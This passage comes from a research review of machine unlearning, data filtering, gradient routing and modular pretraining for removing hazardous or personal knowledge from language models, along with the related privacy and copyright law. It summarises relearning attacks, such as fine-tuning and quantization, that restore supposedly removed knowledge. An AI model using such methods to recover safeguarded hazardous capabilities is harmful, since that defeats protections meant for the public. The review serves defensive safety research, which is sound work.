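which is zero when the two models give every possible next token the same probability. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

Both students produced almost exactly the same outputs as the control, so ordinary unlearning tests could hardly have distinguished the three models. But when the researchers trained all three on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster than the student that started from random weights, which was about as slow as the control. A parallel experiment, in which models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

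Training on outputs stops changing the weights once the outputs match. The old student could match the control by suppressing its Korean, and the loss then did nothing to remove the underlying knowledge. The new student started with no Korean, and copying a teacher that showed none did not teach it any.

In practice there is no control to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. When the teacher had been unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or a method that maximises entropy, distilling it into a fresh student made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as for the control. The result depends on the teacher. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher had 6.8% accuracy on the forgotten operations and only 62% on the retained ones,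 and its student resisted relearning less than the others did.

A fresh student needs a great deal of training. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) saves some of it by damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it. If $\theta_u$ are the unlearned weights and $N$ is random noise, the student starts from

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta N$$

and learns from the undamaged model until it has recovered at least 95% of that model's performance on retained material. With $\alpha=0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ the student is completely new. A higher $\alpha$ made relearning slower but took longer to repair.

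At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute. This saving is modest, and UNDO's greater advantage over filtering is that it needs labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. A company that already plans to distil a model would need little extra compute to unlearn first.

UNDO did less well on a larger model that the researchers hadn't trained themselves. On Gemma 2 2B, it slowed the return of WMDP knowledge but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.9 points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used. The student was also far from a fresh initialization, because $\alpha=0.25$ with no noise only shrinks every weight by a quarter.

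The study's first author has since come to doubt that removal after training can be robust while using little compute. On this view, the same weights support many behaviours, so a capability isn't a separate part that can be cut out. Removing it means rebuilding much of the network's structure, which takes a corresponding amount of compute. Robust removal would then require severe damage to the network, though even that may not be enough.

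This argument is based on experience rather than proof, and the results for CIR and MCU seem to count against it. With those methods combined, Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.4% on biosecurity after relearning, close to guessing, and lost less than a point on MMLU. But CIR and MCU removed a limited list of facts, while Lee and colleagues tried to remove a language and two kinds of arithmetic. A network may store isolated facts separately enough that removing them does little damage to its other abilities, even if the same isn't true of a whole skill.

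### Comparing the results

The table lists the main results for language models. For studies that cover several subjects, it gives the biosecurity figures. The MCU results also use CIR and MLP breaking.

| Method | Model size | Recovery training | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After recovery training | Cost to general performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 8B | 26 attacks, by default 500 steps; average result | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 12.6 points on other MMLU subjects |
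| RMU, same test as TAR | 8B | As for TAR | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 1.5 points on other MMLU subjects |
| Layered RMU | 7B | Questions or text from some parts of the forget set | – | – | Depends on which parts the attacker has | At most a 10% drop allowed |
| CIR with MLP breaking | 8B | 80% of the facts; test on the other 20% | 64.0% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 0.3 points on MMLU |
| MCU | 8B | As for CIR | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 0.6 points on MMLU |
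| LOCUS | 8B | 100 LoRA steps on 100 questions | 64.8% | 37.8% | 58.4% | About 4% across five benchmarks |
| EMBER with feed-forward edit | 8B | Paragraphs about the erased topic | – | 29.1% | 35% | MMLU of 60.4%, against 64.6% with random noise in the embeddings |
| UNDO, strongest setting | 0.1B | Up to 500 steps; worst of several learning rates | – | – | Close to the retrained control | Up to 5% below the unlearned teacher |
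| UNDO on WMDP | 2B | Seven kinds of attack | – | – | Slower recovery than without UNDO | 4.9 points on MMLU |

Rows are comparable only where the methods went through the same test, as CIR and MCU did, and TAR and the RMU baseline. The table can't be used to rank MCU against TAR, because the attacks on them differed in length, data and scoring. Results for the same method can vary widely between tests. After unlearning with RMU, the model regained 86% of the accuracy it had lost on biosecurity in the tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, but 62% in those by Xiao and colleagues. The unlearned model in the second study was also badly damaged, with its MMLU score down from 65.1% to 45.5%. The two studies used different Llama versions, settings and selections of questions, so part of the gap may not be due to the strength of the attacks.

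Even the direction of the bias isn't always clear, because a hundred steps on WMDP questions, as in the LOCUS test, may restore more than 500 steps on less relevant text. Attacks that train on new information about a subject are also harder to interpret than those that test only independent facts. Removal would produce a score near 25% on facts absent from the retraining data. But a control would probably learn something from hundreds of steps on informative text about the same subject, so a model that still scores near 25% after that training suggests an obstacle to learning.

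Sondej and Yang report that, on biosecurity questions, CIR lowered accuracy after relearning by 80 times as much as the best earlier method did. The ratio is so large mainly because the earlier method barely lowered accuracy. Their results also come from only 112 biosecurity and 165 cybersecurity questions, and Xiao and colleagues filtered their questions in the same way. With test sets this small, the 3.3-point difference between CIR and MCU on biosecurity could easily be noise.

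### Who tested the claims

Most of these figures come from the people who proposed the method and also chose the attacks, though their tests can still be demanding. Tamirisa and colleagues added new attacks whenever one broke an earlier version of TAR. This made the test harder, but it also meant they developed the final version knowing many of the attacks it would be tested on. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the one that worked best for the attacker, which reflects a real attack better than an average over the rates would.

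Several defences did worse when other researchers tested them. RMU's low scores rose again after fine-tuning, and SAM resisted fine-tuning less well than hoped. RepNoise, which makes activations on harmful text look random, was designed to resist retraining but weakened under the longer attacks that Lee and colleagues ran. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) partly defeated a version of TAR, but that version makes models refuse harmful requests, which is a different task from removing knowledge.

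CIR has the best outside support of the newer methods. Xiao and colleagues used it as a baseline for MCU, so they had no reason to make it look good, but it still did far better than the methods without it. They used the same model and kind of attack as Sondej and Yang, so their result confirms the original finding but does little to extend it. MCU also passed Xiao and colleagues' own tests on two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, but they did not test whether its effect survives compression to four bits.

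## Filtering or confining knowledge during training

Developers who know in advance what a model shouldn't learn have two alternatives to unlearning. They can filter the relevant text out of the training data, or they can train on it but confine the resulting knowledge to a part of the network that they can later delete.

A model trained on perfectly filtered data is a retrained control, so relearning tests on it measure only how hard the filtered-out subject is to teach.

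### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether filtering their training data could keep them from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. The filter first searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged, so they stay in the training data. A small classifier then determines which of the rest to discard. It used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

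O'Brien and colleagues used only the blocklist for the main stage of training, which covered 500 billion tokens, and discarded every document it flagged, or 8.42% of the total. In a shorter final stage with more specialised text, they removed 9.36% of documents for one model using the blocklist alone, and 4.96% for another using both the blocklist and the classifier. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the filter caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

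Filtering out this text had no visible effect on general ability, as measured by MMLU without its biology subjects and by tests of common sense and reading comprehension. However, none of the models was strong, and O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one answered half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Filtering might do more harm to the general ability of a more capable model.

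They also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on those questions, so a score well above chance (25%) needn't reflect any knowledge of biology. So they used two stricter versions of the test. In one, the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The other kept the multiple-choice format but dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. Filtering lowered scores on this version too, though less than circuit breaking, a post-training method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

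Filtering withstood retraining much better than circuit breaking. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores, as expected if circuit breaking only hides knowledge while filtering keeps the model from learning it.

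This resistance would not delay an attacker for long, since each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training text may be harder to get than computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need.

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data sometimes ended up with models that were easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be abusive without any specialised knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

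### Filtering single tokens

Hazardous passages can appear in otherwise harmless documents, and a model can learn from text scattered in this way. The early language model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the unwanted passages or discard a lot of useful text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They tried to prevent models from learning medicine while still teaching them biology, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marks each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In the simpler version of the method, the model reads every token but trains only on the unmarked ones:

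$$L=-\sum_t m_t\,\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),\qquad m_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if token } x_t \text{ is medical}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The stricter version also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. With the strict version of token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, because their largest and smallest training runs differed by less than that. But on a more direct test, two sets of medical exam questions, the strictly filtered model scored close to chance. It did slightly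 worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

Document filtering did less well when Rathi and Radford retrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers. They counted how many tokens each model needed before it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the model unlearned with RMU, and the strictly token-filtered model needed 13 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues had found a far larger advantage for document filtering, but they compared it with circuit breaking, tested a narrower subject and scored answers to questions. How much longer filtering lasts than unlearning depends on the test.

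Rathi and Radford tested whether a model can still learn to recognise and refuse questions about a topic that was filtered out of its training. They trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. After strict token filtering, the model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model could hardly distinguish medical questions from the rest. Rathi and Radford think token filtering makes the task easy because the model only has to detect words it was never trained on.

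### Gradient routing

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text. *Gradient routing*, introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, trains on that text but controls which part of the network learns from it. They first tried it on a small model of children's stories, with the aim of removing what it learned from stories about forests and trees:

1. **Expand:** Add extra neurons to some of the layers.
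2. **Route:** Train the model from scratch on all the stories. On selected words in the forest stories, reduce or block learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the extra neurons do most of it.
3. **Ablate:** Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

Like filtering, this requires labels, but it can still work when some are missing, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Suppose the labels cover only half of the forest stories. The extra neurons learn about forests from that half, and then help to predict the unlabelled half too. This leaves fewer errors for the rest of the network to learn from, so most of the knowledge still ends up in the extra neurons.

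In a larger model, the researchers routed the single word "California" to one chosen dimension of the activations. After training, the words most closely associated with that dimension included "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", although nobody had routed them. On the stories, routing removed more than filtering whenever some labels were missing, but filtering was more robust to retraining when the labels were complete. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

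#### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues changed the method to reduce this damage. Their version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves a few neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in every layer. In each training step, the weights change by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\;m(x)\odot\nabla_\theta L(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $m(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros, one for each weight. On text about the unwanted topic, $m(x)$ is zero for every weight outside the reserved part, so those weights don't change. The model also practises working without the reserved part. If the unwanted topic is biology, training works as follows:

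| Training text | Weights used for prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens. Filtering the data with the same labels would have left all 144 million unlabelled tokens in the training set. In models from 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less.

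A more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Wikipedia's own classifier labeled the articles, so the labeling errors occurred naturally. The comparison models trained on data that left out either biology articles alone (weak filtering) or biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles (strict filtering). At any given level of performance on other subjects, SGTM was worse at biology than either. It also learned general subjects a little more slowly, equivalent to wasting 5% or 6% of the training compute.

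The researchers then retrained each model until it matched the biology performance of a model trained on all the data. RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, needed 13 million tokens of biology text and weak filtering needed 85 million. SGTM and strict filtering both needed 92 million, seven times as much as RMU and about two thirds of the biology text in the original training set. Part of SGTM's small lead over weak filtering may reflect its weaker general performance, since in the later stages of retraining it did no better than a weakly filtered model that had started with the same general performance.

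#### Several topics in one model

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), from AE Studio and Anthropic, developed a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for companies that want to give different users different capabilities. For instance, a vetted biosecurity laboratory might get a model that knows virology, while the public gets one that doesn't. Filtering would require a separate training run for each model.

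GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive topic to every feed-forward block. If $E_1$ is the ordinary block, called the core, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. On virology text, the core and the virology module make predictions together. The module always learns from the text, but the rest of the network learns from it only some of the time. In the main experiment this happened with a probability of 50%, so GRAM doesn't keep the topic out of the general weights entirely. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it.

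The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Each topic had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives $2^4=16$ configurations. Roland and colleagues tested the six with no modules on, one module on or all four on.

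They measured performance by how long an ordinary model, trained on everything, took to predict a topic equally well. If $s(\ell)$ is the training step at which that model's loss fell to $\ell$,

$$\text{compute ratio}=\frac{s(\ell_{\text{tested model}})}{s(\ell_{\text{ordinary model, fully trained}})}$$

A ratio of 1 matches the ordinary model, and a ratio of 0.5 matches that model halfway through its training. The ratio can't realistically reach 0, because general knowledge of language helps predict any text. In a preliminary experiment on children's stories, a filtered model scored 0.65 on a topic excluded from its training data, and GRAM scored 0.61 with that topic's module turned off.

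On the four realistic topics, GRAM came close to five separately filtered models with a fifth of their training compute. So did a simpler method, which trains one filtered model and adds a LoRA adapter for each topic. GRAM did better in two further tests. With all four modules on, it did as well on virology as with only the virology module on, while the LoRA model got worse on every topic when all its adapters were active. When Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, GRAM's average compute ratio on removed topics was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

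GRAM also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, while an ordinary unlearning method lost most of its effect. But the attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly an eightieth of the text available on each topic. O'Brien and colleagues used 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to restore some of the knowledge, as it would in a filtered model.

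Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with a single run at each of the two largest. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and the gap between removed and retained topics grew with size. They note, however, that larger models are still better at the removed topics than smaller ones. All the tests measured next-token prediction, and nobody yet knows whether the separation would remain after the training that turns such a model into a chatbot.

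When these results came out in July 2026, Anthropic had not used GRAM in any production model and wasn't sure it ever would, according to the company's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

### Mislabelled text

When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their token labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by discarding everything that looked remotely medical, but this hurt performance on other subjects, and the model needed more training to make up for it.

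Absorption gives routing an advantage here, but that advantage is less certain for the errors that matter most. The GRAM and bilingual experiments removed labels at random, so the unlabelled text resembled the labelled text. A real classifier may consistently miss certain kinds of document, such as papers in other languages or discussions that avoid technical terms, and a module trained on ordinary virology papers may not absorb those. The Wikipedia experiment is more reassuring because its errors were natural, but it used a small model and a subject with a clear vocabulary.

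### Knowledge entangled with useful science

A more basic objection is that dangerous knowledge may not be separable from useful knowledge. Making a biological weapon requires a great deal of ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues point out that a filter for weapons-related text might leave enough general biology for a model to infer the rest, while a filter broad enough to prevent this would make the model useless to biologists. The separation is even harder in cybersecurity, since defenders look for the same flaws as attackers.

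In the experiments, strict filtering of Wikipedia made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and token filtering of medicine slightly reduced performance in biology. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it.

GRAM instead keeps the knowledge and restricts who can use it. Even if virology and vaccine research are inseparable, a vetted laboratory can have both. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest that the developer of a filtered model could train the missing material back in for trusted users at a reasonable cost. Both approaches make removing too much less harmful, but everyone else still loses the useful knowledge along with the dangerous part. For example, a small company defending its own network may be refused the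 cybersecurity module for the same reasons as an attacker.

It is also unclear whether switching off a module removes the model's ability to help with dangerous work. GRAM's developers sorted papers by subject and measured how well the model predicted them. A model might predict virology papers badly and still help with a dangerous experiment by using the general biology in its core. Anthropic calls entanglement a deeper open problem for both approaches and says some capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly by any method.

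### Knowledge from the prompt or from inference

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that filtered models, like unlearned ones, can still use information they read, for example through online search. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no longer did so after the researchers fine-tuned the model. They note, however, that a person who can find the passage needs the model less.

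A capable model might also infer what the filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that language models can piece together general knowledge from information in their training data, and asks whether dangerous abilities could emerge from text that passed a filter. In the scaling results, filtering became relatively more effective as models grew, but the models' absolute ability still rose with size, and absolute ability is what matters to a person looking for help with a weapon. Results from models with 5 billion parameters or fewer also provide little evidence of what a much more capable model could infer.

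Rathi and Radford themselves think the trend could reverse, with large models learning dangerous skills from the few examples the filter misses. They argue that filtering would still be useful, because such a model would have to reason at length about the topic, giving a monitoring system more chances to detect it. That helps a company that runs the model itself, but someone who downloads open weights can leave the monitoring out.

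### Requests that arrive after training

Developers must decide what to filter or route before training. If a patient asks a company to remove their medical record from a finished model, it is too late to filter the record, and there is no module containing only that record for the company to delete.

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed a way to prepare for deletion requests without knowing which data they will cover. The method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), splits the training data into $S$ separate shards and trains a separate model on each. These models exchange no information during training, and the system combines their answers, for example by majority vote. Training divides each shard into slices, adds them one at a time, and saves a copy of the weights before each addition.

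To delete a record, the company finds the one model that was trained on it, goes back to the copy saved before training on the slice of data that contains the record, and retrains from there without it. The other models were never trained on the record, so they don't need retraining. This is called exact unlearning because the resulting system was trained without the record. Nobody has to test whether any trace survives.

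With 20 shards, one deletion requires retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. The saving shrinks when many requests arrive together, a weakness noted in *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024). If $k$ requests fall on shards at random, the expected share of shards affected is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^k$$

For 20 shards and 50 requests, that is about 92%. Using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion but, as *SoK* (2026) explains, increases training and storage requirements.

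Large language models make these problems worse. They owe much of their ability to training on enormous amounts of text, and each SISA model is trained on only a fraction of it. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA keeps its accuracy on simple tasks but must be combined with other techniques on complex ones. Every answer would also require running all the models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) adds that even partial retraining is prohibitively expensive for models this large, and that sharding doesn't help once a company has trained and deployed an ordinary model. SISA is also poorly suited to removing a whole subject, because text about virology, or quotations from a famous novel, would probably appear in every shard.

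*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies a related idea to language models with up to 37 billion parameters. Each data owner trains a separate module, called an expert, on its own private data, and the final model combines these experts with one trained on public text. An owner can later withdraw its expert without retraining. This would suit a newspaper that might want to remove its whole archive, as long as copies of the articles aren't also in the public data. Removing a single article would still require retraining the newspaper's expert.

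## What laws and companies rely on when they ask a model to forget

The law determines what people can demand once their data is in a finished model, and most of the relevant laws are older than chatbots. Few of them specify whether companies can suppress the information or must remove it from the weights.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. According to *SoK*, the right applies when the company no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully, or when the person withdraws consent. A company that made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others who process it about the request. These rules have exceptions, for example when another law requires the company to keep the data.

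The right clearly covers a training dataset on a company's servers. *SoK* describes a growing need for unlearning under such laws, and many technical papers assume that Article 17 also covers a model trained on that dataset. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), who include both lawyers and computer scientists, point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this is still debated. They think that requiring a company to erase a whole model because one person asked would probably be an extreme reading of the article.

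They find the closest parallel to suppression in a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which required Google to hide certain links when someone searched for a person's name, but only on its versions for EU member states. The court didn't necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. It also accepted imperfect measures, as long as they would "at the very least, seriously discourage" users in the EU from reaching the links. By analogy, a chatbot that reliably declines to give someone's address might comply with the law even if its weights still hold the address. But a search engine mostly links to pages that other people publish, while a developer that releases a model's weights also releases whatever they contain.

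### When a model contains personal data

The most detailed official guidance is the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB's job is to make privacy regulators apply the GDPR consistently. Ireland's regulator had asked it whether a model trained on personal data ever counts as anonymous. An anonymous model would fall outside the GDPR.

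The board answered that this depends on the model. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights even though they contain no readable record. A model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident

Regulators have to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, along with their cost and how technology may develop. They also have to consider direct access to the model, even by people who were not supposed to have it. In a webinar, the EDPB secretariat (2025) described the bar for anonymity as high.

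Shallow unlearning would probably not meet this standard for a model with open weights. Output filters and unlearning that holds only against prompts address the second condition but not the first. Anyone can compress a downloaded model to four bits or fine-tune it on a few related questions, and experiments have recovered supposedly forgotten facts both ways with little effort. A regulator could reasonably count these methods among the likely means, although this is an inference from the board's test, not a ruling. A company that keeps its weights private has a better case, since an attacker would have to steal them first.

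A model that isn't anonymous can still be lawful, but the company needs a legal basis for using the personal data in it. Many companies rely on "legitimate interest", which applies only if the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh the company's. Suppressing personal data can help a company meet this condition. The EDPB's list of safeguards includes output filters and further training that tries to remove or suppress personal data. It also suggests letting people report when a model repeats their data, so that the company can reproduce the problem and try unlearning. But the board presents these measures mainly as additions to what the law already requires, and listing them doesn't mean that they would satisfy a valid erasure request.

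Newer guidance concentrates on the period before a model is released, which makes sense given how hard it is to remove anything later. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, mention deleting or anonymising scraped personal data as soon as possible and limiting how much a model memorises. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a voluntary scheme in which the regulator tries to influence AI products before they launch.

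The GDPR itself may change. The EU member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI on personal data under legitimate interest, without consent (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Fewer people might then be able to demand erasure on the ground that the training was unlawful. The position keeps the current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the board's test for anonymity would keep its legal basis. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

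### Orders to delete data or whole models

If a company unlawfully trained a model on personal data, regulators can impose measures beyond what an individual requests. The EDPB says they can fine the company, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any such order must be proportionate, and regulators may consider technical and financial feasibility and whether the company could fix the problem itself, for instance by retraining.

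US lawyers call the deletion of a model *algorithmic disgorgement*. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos, as well as some of the photos. Suppression can't satisfy an order like this, because the company has to give up the model itself. Losing a small, specialised model is manageable, but destroying a large language model over a fraction of its training data would be far more drastic. It is unclear whether a regulator or court would consider that proportionate.

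Unlearning appeals to companies and regulators as a middle way between destroying a model and leaving it unchanged. It could also let companies meet deadlines that are too short for retraining. California's privacy law, for example, gives a business 45 days to respond to a deletion request, or 90 with an extension.

But unlearning can delay deletion in another way. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods train on the forget set, so the company has to keep the data it was asked to delete. Companies often process requests in batches, so the wait can last months, and a data breach in that time would expose the people who had asked to be forgotten.

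Their method, RELOAD, avoids this by saving one piece of information at the end of the original training, namely the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset $D$. Because the total loss is the sum of the losses on its parts, the company can delete a record at once and later recover its share by subtraction:

$$\nabla L(D_F)=\nabla L(D)-\nabla L(D_R)$$

RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent in this direction, resets the weights most closely tied to the deleted data, and fine-tunes the model on retained data. On Llama 2 7B this took less than eight minutes. With two TOFU authors to forget, it passed the benchmark's statistical test with a p-value of 0.40, compared with 0.58 for NPO with a retain term. But anyone who has the saved gradient and the remaining data can do the same subtraction, and earlier research has partly reconstructed training examples from gradients. Newatia and colleagues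 argue this would be difficult here but don't claim it is impossible.

### Why removing data does not prevent an output

Much of the confusion about these rules comes from treating two complaints as one. A person may object to a company using their data at all, or to what the model tells other people. Bogen and colleagues argue that these complaints need different remedies, neither of which can replace the other.

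Suppose a company removes every document that contains a certain phone number and retrains the model from scratch. This is the strictest form of removal, and it fully answers the complaint that the company used the data without consent. The new model might still produce the number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. More seriously, a model could learn from data about many similar people how age, address and other details relate to an illness. If a user then enters those details about someone whose record the company removed, the model may correctly infer that person's diagnosis, so even successful removal may not protect their privacy.

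The opposite case is a model that never reveals the record but still holds it. That helps a person worried about exposure, but not someone who never agreed to the training, and it wouldn't comply with a law that explicitly required removal.

Bogen and colleagues add that controlling a model's outputs doesn't control what people do with them, and that both removal and suppression tend to affect material nobody meant to change. They also question how well anyone can define the forget set. Training data isn't sorted by person. A company asked to delete all images of someone has to find them with imperfect tools, then decide whether to include family photographs or pictures where the person is only in the background.

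The retrained control has this problem too, because somebody has to choose which documents to leave out of its training data. If they choose the wrong ones, the control is a poor standard. Benchmarks such as TOFU avoid this difficulty by using invented facts, but a real company can't.

Bogen and colleagues conclude that judges and regulators should ask for reasonable best efforts, and focus more on whether a developer took sensible steps than on whether the result was perfect. This standard is realistic, but it makes the choice of test very important. A developer could make a sincere effort, test the model with the same questions used in training, and report a success that a few reworded questions would disprove.

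### Copyright and music

In copyright, it matters whether the law treats a model's weights as a copy of the work. Two European courts came to different conclusions in November 2025. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and that both the memorisation and the chatbot's recital of the lyrics infringed copyright. On that reasoning, blocking the output would leave an infringing copy in the weights. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because the model didn't store them. The courts applied different laws to different facts. Both were first-instance decisions, and neither settled the question.

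The US disputes that Bogen and colleagues discuss concern training data and outputs. An output can infringe if it is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and courts have no formula for deciding that. The same picture may be lawful as a parody but not as a substitute for the original. An unlearning method can't make this distinction, so one strong enough to prevent every infringing image of a character would also block lawful ones.

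Removing the protected works may not be enough either. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because its training set includes people's own photographs of him, for instance from visits to Disney World. An output filter needs information about Spider-Man to recognise him, so a company that uses one to block him can't erase him from the system as a whole.

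A company might also retrain a model without an artist's work and use the result as evidence in court. If the retrained model produces the same picture, the work would seem not to have caused it. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other copies or imitations of the work may remain in the training data, and because two models trained on exactly the same data can respond differently to the same prompt.

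AI developers reassure musicians that a company can always take their songs out of a model later, according to the trade press article *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026). Chris Castle of the website MusicTechPolicy considers that promise close to fiction, and in 2026 he set up a collection of research on unlearning for musicians to use in negotiations. He warns them that a contract to leave songs out of *future* training doesn't show that an existing model has forgotten the songs.

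This account comes from rights holders, who have an interest in getting paid before training starts. Castle's distinction is still correct. A company can keep a promise to train its next model without a song, but a promise to make the current model forget the song depends on methods that often fail on text. A musician can check which promise a contract makes. The experiments on language models don't show how well these methods work on music, but they are a good reason to ask for evidence.

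### Hazardous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues quote several documents from 2025 in which developers raise concerns about hazardous knowledge. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and Google DeepMind warned that a model released within months might reach the company's critical level.

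The published safeguards either filter the training data or screen requests to the finished model and its answers. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025. Anthropic added classifiers to Claude Opus 4 that block certain dangerous requests and answers. It is unclear whether any major developer has used unlearning on a released model. A system card that doesn't mention unlearning is only weak evidence that the developer didn't use it, because developers can suppress knowledge through many kinds of further training without calling it unlearning.

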